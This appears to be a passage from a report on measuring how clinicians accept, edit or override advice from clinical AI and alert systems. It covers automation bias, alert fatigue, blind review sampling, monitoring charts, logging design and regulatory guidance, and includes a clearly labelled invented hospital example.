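In the trial, about four in every 100 red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who wants a left-in-red rate of zero has to clear those as well, by changing the plan or by editing the note until the alert is no longer red. Explaining the decision in the note does not always clear the alert. One clinician complained that the tool "rates me red" for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Another reported red alerts for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate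 dose.

The color is also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues compared the final color in each category with the physicians' ratings.

| Category | Error rate when the last output was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

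Visits rated red for diagnosis or treatment contained many more errors than those rated green, so clearing red alerts in these categories is a reasonable goal. But physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits rated red for diagnosis. For tests, the color had no clear relation to errors, so a ranking that counts red alerts in any category pressures clinicians to order or cancel tests for little apparent benefit.

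Clinicians could also clear an alert by improving the note without improving the care. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes as the physicians did, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may reflect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who spend weeks clearing alerts from one OpenAI model may learn to write notes that another rates highly.

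The physicians' ratings are evidence against the worst version of this worry, that the ranking led many clinicians to accept bad advice. That should have increased errors, but errors fell, and no type of error became more common in the AI group. Penda's safety reports from the rollout also include no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk for a patient.

But a fall in total errors can hide some cases where clinicians accept wrong advice, as it did among the physicians who used CORA. To detect these cases, Penda would need to measure the share of right decisions that clinicians kept despite a wrong alert, called relative self-reliance, before and after the ranking began. The rollout paper does not report this comparison. The trial's 42 bad alerts come from a period without added incentives, so they could serve as a rough baseline if Penda ranks its clinicians again.

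Penda could also have a physician review a sample of the visits left in red before they count against anyone. By the trial panel's standard, only 18 of 232 refusals were justified, so the review would rarely change a clinician's rank. But it would show clinicians that they are allowed to refuse a wrong alert, which a ranking based only on left-in-red rates does not.

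## What do acceptance, edit and override rates show?

Penda designed the left-in-red rate for its own tool, but most hospitals can calculate how often clinicians accept, edit or override a tool's outputs. These rates measure what clinicians did with the advice, not whether it was right. A ward that checks carefully can therefore have the same acceptance rate as one that hardly checks.

### What each rate counts

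Each rate is a share of the outputs that clinicians were shown over some period:

acceptance rate = outputs used as they stood / outputs shown

edit rate = outputs changed before use / outputs shown

override rate = outputs decided against / outputs shown

Acceptance, edit and override rates add up to 100% only if clinicians respond to every output. The edit rate counts edited outputs, whereas the scribe vendor at the University of California, Davis, counted changed words.

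A hospital could also calculate these rates by dividing by the number of outputs the software generated, or the number clinicians opened. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 outputs and 800 reach a clinician's screen. Clinicians open 400 of those, accepting 280, editing 80 and overriding 40.

| Rate | Of 1,000 generated | Of 800 shown | Of 400 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 28% | 35% | 70% |
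| Edit | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| Override | 4% | 5% | 10% |

A vendor could truthfully report that clinicians accept 70% of the advice, while a critic could report that they use barely a quarter of it unchanged. The rate among outputs opened better reflects how clinicians treat advice they have probably read, and the rate among outputs shown better reflects the tool's effect on the ward.

Some of the alarms a system generates may be deliberately withheld from clinicians. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe software in a Swiss intensive care unit that warns of failing circulation or breathing. They found that 16.5% of its alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely, so the team stopped sending those alarms to physicians. If the software generated 1,000 alarms, 165 were withheld and physicians acted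 on 400, the response rate would be 40% of alarms generated but 48% of alarms shown.

Some responses to alerts are neither acceptance nor override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times and asked for a reminder at the next visit 182 times. Counting every alert that was not overridden as accepted would give an acceptance rate of 40%. If the postponed alerts are not counted as accepted, the rate is at most 26%.

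Repeated alerts also distort the rates. If a doctor overrides the same warning for one patient nine times and accepts a different warning once, the override rate is 90% when every alert is counted but 50% when each distinct warning is counted once. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that at two hospitals in Riyadh, one prescription for 9 mg of warfarin could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts if the doctor combined several tablet strengths to make up the dose.

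Combining the rates for different kinds of alert can hide even more. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions flagged by mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those flagged by warnings and 1.0% of those flagged by reminders. The combined rate is 33%, which is not close to any of the three. If the hospital switched off the reminders, the combined rate would rise to 56% even if no doctor behaved differently.

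### Why an acceptance rate cannot reveal automation bias

Let *q* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that clinicians accept, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then:

acceptance rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose two wards use a tool that is right 90% of the time. Clinicians in Ward A accept 95% of its right outputs and 35% of its wrong ones. Clinicians in Ward B accept 89% of both. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

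| Result | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 of 900 | 801 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 35 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| All outputs accepted | 890 (89%) | 890 (89%) |
| Overrides that rejected a wrong output | 65 of 110 (59%) | 11 of 110 (10%) |

Clinicians on Ward B accept about two and a half times as many wrong outputs as those on the other ward, but the two wards have identical acceptance and override rates. The difference is visible only if someone checks which outputs were wrong.

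Knowing a tool's accuracy isn't enough to work out from its acceptance rate how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. If a tool is right 90% of the time and clinicians accept 89% of its outputs, they could be accepting none of the wrong outputs, all of them or any share in between. The share of right outputs they accept, however, must be between about 88% and 99%. When a tool is usually right, its acceptance rate mostly measures how clinicians treat its right outputs.

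Changes in acceptance rate over time are just as ambiguous. Ward A's rate would rise from 89% to 92% if the vendor improved the tool's accuracy from 90% to 95%, or if the tool stayed the same and clinicians began accepting 65% of its wrong outputs instead of 35%.

An acceptance rate becomes informative when many outputs are known to be wrong. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Each clinician judged ten real cases, chosen so that five of the predictions were wrong. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones.

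This result is worrying, but it comes from only ten clinicians, and the wrong predictions seemed to concern harder cases. The researchers also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision.

The clinicians also did not record their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, which is a weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that asking for a decision before and after the advice has become standard in recent studies. It distinguishes the agreement fraction (how often people agree with the AI) from the switch fraction (how often they change their first decision after seeing its advice). The switch fraction and relative AI reliance both require a first decision, which hospital logs rarely contain.

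### The long record of overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have used alerts about drug doses, allergies and interactions for decades. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and do not use machine learning, but they provide by far the largest record of clinicians rejecting computer advice.

Override rates have long been high, and recent figures are no lower. A 2006 review found rates of 49% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at one Canadian hospital saw 850,672 medication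 alerts in 2023, or about 2,300 a day, and overrode 98%. The team checked 65 logged overrides against patients' charts and could confirm only 88%, because some of the alerts were missing from the charts.

A 98% override rate could mean that clinicians were negligent or that nearly all the alerts were useless. To find out which, someone has to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and few researchers report such judgements. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

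In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 496 overridden interaction alerts from primary care practices in the Boston area and found 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, so it is serious that about a third of the overrides were inappropriate. In some of these cases, patients received drug combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. But the researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate without reviewing the patients' charts.

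In Riyadh, clinicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. The results below for five alert types show why the override rate is a poor measure of danger. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
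|---|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 97.8% | 88.9% | 11 |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 86.5% | 13 |
| Drug interaction | 97.3% | 83.9% | 16 |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 43.2% | 28 |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 62.2% | 35 |

A hospital that started with the alert type overridden most often would work on dose alerts, although clinicians inappropriately overrode a far larger share of allergy alerts. Each figure in the judgement column is based on only 36 or 37 overrides, so the exact order is uncertain. The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of overrides from most alert types, but duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of all alerts, so the 79.5% does not describe the average override.

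O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. This range probably reflects differences in the alerts and the reviewers' standards, as well as in how careful the clinicians were.

Override rates also vary with the patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of these alerts in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. Across all specialties, they accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 96% when the patient had not. The difference between the two specialties may arise because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs.

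### Repeated alerts, workload and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts, including important ones, after receiving too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Hospitals often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. But only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported how it measured alert fatigue, and that review just counted alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more alerts or more work. If they become desensitized, their response to a new alert should decline over the months.

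The results partly supported the idea that overload lowers acceptance. For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients seen later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

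These comparisons were between clinicians, so other differences between their patients may explain part of the result. The records also contained no measure of time pressure, which clinicians mention in interviews. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason.

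Once clinicians in the New York study had overridden a drug alert, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. A doctor who has considered an interaction and accepted the risk has little reason to decide differently when the same alert returns next month, though the repeated overrides could also be a dangerous habit. In either case, the repeats add thousands of overrides to the log, so the override count overstates how many separate decisions clinicians made.

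Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. Overriding it was sensible, and a high override rate could help a hospital find such faults.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it requires repeated chart reviews. But it would distinguish clinicians who have stopped paying attention from those who were right to reject bad alerts all along.

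### Reasons picked from a menu

Many systems prompt clinicians to choose a reason for an override, but these reasons are weak evidence for judging whether the override was appropriate. Clinicians choose them to get past a screen, from a list someone else wrote, and usually after they have made the decision.

The most common override reason in the Boston study was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the clinician had ordered the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). In 80 cases the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the researchers found a possible justification in the notes for 70 of them, so a blank reason was not a reliable sign of carelessness.

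In Riyadh, clinicians most often chose "physician approved override" as their reason (43% of overrides), which only repeats that the physician overrode the alert. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. They typed their own reason for fewer than 1%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

Many menu options also describe what the clinician plans to do next, not why they overrode the alert. For the blood pressure alert, 650 of the 742 overrides came with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These clinicians may have agreed with the alert and meant to act later, so some of the logged overrides may be delayed acceptances. A hospital can find out whether they followed through only by looking for the later measurement or prescription.

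More specific feedback is easier to verify. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which a clinician who disagrees can enter the corrected label and what happened next. A reviewer can check a corrected label against the image, which is impossible with an entry like "clinical judgement".

### Do clinicians simply accept or reject advice?

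Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even perfect records of acceptance would leave out much of how clinicians use AI. They say the usual measures assume that the AI and the clinician are doing the same task, and that the clinician ends it by accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. They see four problems with these assumptions.

- Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it that leads somewhere else.
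- A tool may play a different role in a study than on the ward, where its advice may appear too late.
- The AI's task may be a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that nobody planned, such as showing an explanation to a patient or a colleague.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of complex treatment decisions, clinicians often said that they agreed or disagreed with the AI, but these reactions affected their reasoning in different ways. When they were uncertain, they often didn't say so but tried a small treatment, such as a little fluid, to see how the patient responded. Suppose a doctor plans to give a liter of fluid, the AI advises against fluids, and the doctor gives a quarter of a liter. A log that records only acceptances and overrides would count this as an override, although the advice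 may have cut the dose by 75%.

A doctor who rejects a score may still move their own estimate towards it, which is known as anchoring. Conversely, a doctor who accepts a recommendation to order a test may have been about to order it anyway. An acceptance or override therefore does not prove whether the AI influenced the decision.

Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep these measures but make them more realistic, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a patient, instead of accepting or rejecting one.

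Researchers can't monitor a whole hospital through interviews and realistic experiments, however. Noori and colleagues collected about 3.1 million records of AI use from four pilots, far more than any team could observe. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracked how often people and imaging AI agreed at several sites and found that the patterns differed between sites. Confirmed diagnoses are often unavailable in routine care, so agreement may be the only measure a hospital can track every day.

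Logs are therefore essential for detecting changes, such as a ward that stops opening a tool or a sudden rise in overrides after an update. But collecting more of them doesn't show whether clinicians judged the advice well. In Riyadh, 4.4 million logged alerts could not show this, and the available evidence came from two pharmacists' examination of 307 cases.

### Circular evidence

To calculate how often clinicians accept wrong outputs, a hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong. The easiest standard is the clinician's final decision, but that decision isn't an independent check on the AI if the AI influenced it.

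If a hospital counts an output as right whenever the clinician agreed with it, the tool's measured accuracy equals its acceptance rate. When Ward A's clinicians start accepting 65% of wrong outputs instead of 35%, the tool seems to improve from 89% to 92% accuracy. If they accept every output, its measured accuracy is 100%, although one output in ten is still wrong.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that hospitals fairly commonly check AI results against radiologists' reports because the comparison is relatively simple. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that automates the comparison by having a language model extract diagnoses from the reports. The comparison is useful if the radiologist wrote the report without seeing the AI's result. Otherwise, agreement may only show that the radiologist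 followed the AI.

Patient outcomes are more independent, but treatment can change them. Suppose a sepsis alert is right, the doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never becomes seriously ill. A reviewer who looks only for serious illness may count the alert as false. The opposite error occurs if the doctor records a sepsis diagnosis only because of the alert and the reviewer counts it as confirmation.

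AI can also influence the data it later receives. In the Swiss unit, laboratory testing increased after the software's alarms. The software's risk estimates fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even for patients who were about to deteriorate. A patient who triggers no alarm may therefore get fewer tests, which would make a later alarm less likely.

Using another AI model as the judge does not remove the problem, because that model may miss the same errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that the physicians had rated unsafe.

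Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who audit an AI judge not see its verdict, and that they review a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements. The same precautions make sense when auditing clinicians' decisions. A hospital that reviews only overrides would examine 110 of every 1,000 outputs in Ward B and find 11 wrong ones. It would miss the other 89 wrong outputs because clinicians had accepted them.

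## How can usage data test a hospital's assumptions?

A hospital can test the six review assumptions by deciding in advance which data would prove each one false. The acceptance rate is too crude for this because it mostly measures how clinicians respond to correct outputs. The table lists a more specific signal for each assumption.

| Review assumption | Data to collect | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
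| The clinician sees the output before deciding | Times when the output appeared, when the clinician opened it and when they entered the decision | Clinicians often enter the decision first |
| The clinician forms an independent judgement | A first opinion, recorded before the output appears, in a random sample of cases | Clinicians accept many more wrong outputs when nobody asks for a first opinion |
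| The clinician has time and information to check | How long the output stayed open, and what else the clinician opened | Viewing times are shorter than the least time needed to read the output |
| The clinician rejects wrong outputs and keeps right ones | Acceptance of outputs known to be wrong and of outputs known to be right | The two rates are similar |
| Rejecting costs no more than accepting | Clicks, typing and later work that each choice requires | Rejecting takes clearly more work |
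| The record shows what happened | Share of log entries with every field filled in | Nobody can reconstruct a past case from the log |

Timestamps can prove that an output came too late to influence a decision, as when a doctor orders antibiotics at 14:02 and opens the sepsis alert at 14:05. But a doctor who opens the alert before ordering may also have already decided, so the measured share of late outputs is a minimum.

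To test whether clinicians judge cases independently, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording their first and final decisions, as the CORA researchers did. A hospital should randomly select the cases in which it asks clinicians for an opinion before showing them the AI's output. If clinicians accept 30% of wrong outputs in those cases and 50% in the others, they probably do not form a comparable judgement when they are not asked for one.

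Viewing time is most useful for long outputs. An 80-word explanation takes about 20 seconds to read at the speed assumed earlier for draft notes, so a nurse who closes it after five seconds may have read the most important line but not the whole explanation. A colored warning takes almost no time to read, so the hospital can instead check whether the clinician opened the laboratory results or images needed to judge it.

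The easiest thing to measure is how much work it takes to accept or reject an output. Someone can do both with the same output in a test copy of the software, count the clicks and typed words, and time the work that follows. This does not capture a clinician's fear of a lawsuit.

### What to log

Noori and colleagues designed a standard log entry called MedLog. Its nine fields cover an event number with times, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The software creates the entry when the model starts, so the log includes failed runs.

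To test the clinician's review, a hospital should also log when the output appeared on the screen, when the clinician opened and closed it, which responses were available, and what the clinician finally decided. It needs to record how many hours into the shift the clinician was and how many patients they had at the time.

The log should include cases where the tool flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI* points out that when the tool and the clinician both miss a diagnosis, the incident report describes a human error and does not mention the AI. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) warns that a tool that learns from its users can treat uncritical acceptance as endorsement. If it then shows some recommendations less often, clinicians make fewer of the overrides that would correct it, which leaves another gap in the log. The paper therefore recommends monitoring what the system has stopped recommending.

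Any hospital log will miss some use, such as a question a doctor types into a chatbot on their own phone. Noori and colleagues also warn against keeping detailed entries only for risky cases, because automation bias may develop slowly in routine ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes a template for overseeing AI in radiology, with tools for replaying past cases from the logs. Replay is also a good test of the log. A hospital can pick 30 old cases and ask someone who was not involved to work out from the log what the clinician saw, when they saw it and what they did next.

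### Splitting the results

A hospital-wide average can hide a problem that occurs only on night shifts or in one department, so the hospital should split its results by hour of shift, workload, clinician and model version. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* adds specialty, ward and seniority. It notes that a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may have different problems.

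Clinicians using the same AI may also receive advice of different quality. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning, because each person gave it different images. A hospital that compared these people's acceptance rates without checking how accurate the AI was for each of them could easily blame the wrong people.

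Noori and colleagues found that a tetanus model in a Vietnamese intensive care unit gave a probability of at least 90% in 39.8% of its night alerts and 14.6% of its day alerts. If clinicians accepted more alerts at night, they might simply be responding to the higher probabilities.

Splitting the data many ways also produces false leads. If a hospital compares 40 clinicians with the average and flags any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, it should expect to flag about two even if all 40 behave identically.

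### Blind review of a random sample

A blind review to identify wrong outputs could go as follows.

1. Draw a random sample from all the outputs shown, whether clinicians accepted them or not.
2. Give a reviewer the information that the clinician had at the time. Hide the AI's output, the clinician's decision and what happened later, unless a later test such as a biopsy settles the question.
3. Ask the reviewer to record every answer they would consider acceptable.
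4. Have someone else compare those answers with the AI's output and mark the output right or wrong.
5. Send every apparent error to a second blinded reviewer.
6. Match the results to the log, and calculate acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs.

The second reviewer matters because right outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the first reviewer finds them all, but also marks 2% of the 960 right outputs as wrong. That adds about 19 right outputs to the 40 wrong ones. If clinicians accept half of the wrong outputs and 95% of the right ones, the hospital will calculate that they accept about 65% of wrong outputs, when the true figure is 50%.

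The sample also has to be large, because only the wrong outputs in it count towards the result. For an acceptance rate *p* among *n* wrong outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The table assumes that 4% of outputs are wrong, that clinicians accept about half of those, and that each review takes three minutes.

| Outputs reviewed | Wrong outputs found | Margin of error | Reviewers' time |
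|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 31 points | 12.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 | 15 points | 50 hours |
| 2,400 | 96 | 10 points | 120 hours |
| 9,600 | 384 | 5 points | 480 hours |

After 1,000 reviews, the hospital would know only that clinicians accept between about 35% and 65% of wrong outputs. If half of the 40 wrong outputs came from early in the shift and half from late, the difference between the two acceptance rates would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger when a few clinicians account for many of the cases.

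Clinicians can rate outputs faster if they already know the patient. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians in the Davis scribe pilot took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, but most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

### Planted test cases

By planting 40 wrong outputs, a hospital gets as many errors to study as it would from 1,000 reviews. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes a similar method in its general advice on auditing AI. In *Human review*, it suggests that organizations consider "mystery shopping", giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

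Secretly showing staff a wrong output to test whether they catch it may be acceptable when a bank uses a made-up loan application, but a wrong output about a real patient can harm that patient. The hospital could have a second person intercept the decision before anyone acts on it, but that person could also miss the error, and the patient has not agreed to the risk. Covert tests may also teach staff to distrust correct outputs, which would harm other patients.

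Simulation is safer than testing clinicians during real care. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends including intentionally wrong AI outputs in clinicians' training. A hospital could use invented patients in a test copy of the record, tell staff that some outputs will be wrong, and report results only for groups. The best errors to plant are ones the tool has actually made and a blind review has caught, since invented errors may be easier to notice.

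Clinicians who expect errors in a simulation will probably check more carefully than usual, so the simulation tends to underestimate how often they accept wrong outputs in practice. If they accept many even in the simulation, the hospital has a serious problem, but accepting few is weaker evidence that they catch errors in practice.

### Shadow mode and charts

Shadow mode can show how often clinicians would have made the recommended decision anyway, much as it did at Penda. Suppose clinicians who see a tool's output follow it 89% of the time, while those who don't see it make the decision it recommends 80% of the time. Seeing the output accounts for nine of those 89 percentage points. The comparison requires randomly assigning who sees the output, which is easiest to justify before launch, when nobody knows whether the tool helps.

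To notice changes after launch, a hospital can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small shifts that might look like chance in any one week:

new total = old total + this week's rate − expected rate − allowance

The total returns to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Suppose clinicians normally accept 80% of outputs, with a standard deviation of two points from week to week. The hospital sets the allowance at one point and the warning level at eight. Weekly rates of 83%, 84%, 83% and 85% produce totals of 2, 5, 7 and 11, so the chart gives a warning in the fourth week, although none of these rates is as much as three standard deviations above normal.

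Noori and colleagues used the same proportions for the allowance and warning level when they tracked differences in an AI model's accuracy between men and women in Bern. Their chart briefly crossed the warning level in February 2026 and then fell back, probably because some periods included few patients. A warning is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that anything has changed.

The cause may be a change in the data. In mid-2023, monitoring at the Israeli health provider Clalit detected a shift in the results of one blood test that a risk model used as an input. The laboratory had switched to a new test kit in March. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falls in the model's performance. A hospital could add a third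 test for changes in how clinicians respond to the model.

### An invented investigation

The following hospital and all its figures are invented. Its emergency department uses a tool that suggests how urgently each patient needs care and explains why in about 50 words, which take 13 seconds to read. Nurses on 12-hour shifts accept or change the suggestion. After two months, the log shows that they accept 83% of suggestions in the first four hours of a shift and 91% in the last four. Median viewing time falls from 21 seconds to 6.

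The hospital first checks whether the tool is more accurate late in the shift, which would justify clinicians accepting more of its suggestions then. Blinded reviewers assess 400 suggestions from each period.

| Result of the blind review | First four hours | Last four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were right | 340 of 400 (85%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Right suggestions accepted | 313 of 340 (92%) | 324 of 340 (95%) |
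| Wrong suggestions accepted | 18 of 60 (30%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

The tool's accuracy stays the same throughout the shift, but nurses accept more than twice as many wrong suggestions at the end of it. The team still has to rule out innocent explanations.

| Possible explanation | Check | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who arrive late in the shift have simpler problems | Compare patients with the same complaint, and have the reviewers rate difficulty | The difference remains |
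| The time of day matters, not the hour of shift | Compare nurses working at the same time who started at different times | Nurses in their tenth hour accept more than those in their second |
| Different nurses work the late hours | Compare each nurse's early and late hours | 17 of 22 nurses accept more late in the shift |
| An update changed or shortened the explanations | Split by model version and count the words | The version and length stayed the same |
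| Nurses became faster as they learned the tool | Compare early and late hours within the same week | The gap appears every week |
| The log measures viewing time wrongly | Watch 20 uses and time them | The times match |
| The difference is due to chance | Calculate its confidence interval | 18 to 52 points |

The nurses then explain that they rarely get a break after the sixth hour. The hospital provides cover for a 20-minute break in the eighth hour on randomly chosen days, and repeats the review for the last four hours. Nurses accept 24 of 60 wrong suggestions (40%) on days with the break and 38 of 60 (63%) on days without it. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 41. They accept about 95% of correct suggestions on both kinds of day, so the break has not simply made them reject more suggestions overall.

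The hospital makes the break permanent. The two reviews covered 1,600 suggestions and took about 80 hours. The reviews could be this small because the tool was wrong 15% of the time and the differences were large. If the tool had been wrong 4% of the time, finding as many errors would have required reviewing 6,000 suggestions.

### What hospitals and regulators monitor now

Most existing monitoring focuses on the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The Stanford brief proposes a system that estimates the uncertainty in a brain-bleed detector's result for each scan and alerts the clinician. This could help radiologists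 decide when to look more closely, but it does not measure whether they do.

Stanford Health Care has one of the more complete monitoring programs. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it checks whether each system is running properly, remains accurate, and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do. The software company Censinet reports that Stanford also tracks acceptance and override rates for a tool that predicts low-value laboratory tests, though a vendor's web page is weak evidence.

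The University of California, San Francisco, used an expert panel to choose measures for its AI scribe. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains that panelists rated each candidate measure from 1 to 9, and that a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The feasibility threshold is sensible, but it may favor measures that software collects automatically over blind reviews, which take clinicians' time.

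Penda focused its monitoring much more on clinicians. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinical leaders could see the inputs, colored outputs and final notes for more than 8,000 model runs a day.

Official guidance rarely requires hospitals to measure how clinicians respond to AI. In the United States, FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how usage patterns affect the performance of AI devices over time, and what should prompt closer evaluation. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stressed that the document was not guidance. The Joint Commission's voluntary certification covers monitoring of safety, effectiveness and "responsible use", according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. That wording could include measuring clinicians' responses but doesn't clearly require it.

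The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organizations to audit clinical notes, monitor usage and collect data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England published a third version on 29 July 2026. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England also says it expects organizations to consider automation bias. It has promised further guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

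Local organizations have most of the responsibility. In March 2026, the health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament that the government had made no central assessment of support for AI tools after deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). An independent commission set up by the UK's medical device regulator published its final report on 10 September, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The commission recommended continuous monitoring throughout a device's life. It also proposed staged authorizations for new AI models, which *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The government had not formally responded when Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* was published.

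### Staff surveillance and vendors' logs

A log detailed enough to test these assumptions also records how long each nurse looked at each screen. Managers could use it to discipline nurses or push them to work faster. Staff who fear this can leave windows open while doing something else, or override a few correct outputs to look independent. Noori and colleagues list Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target, among the risks of logging.

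Data protection law can push organizations to monitor individual staff. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's early view that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law might then treat their decisions as fully automated. But high agreement may only mean that the tool is accurate, so hospitals should conduct a blind review of some cases before anyone questions the clinician. The same post says reviewers must be confident they won't be penalized for overriding the AI.

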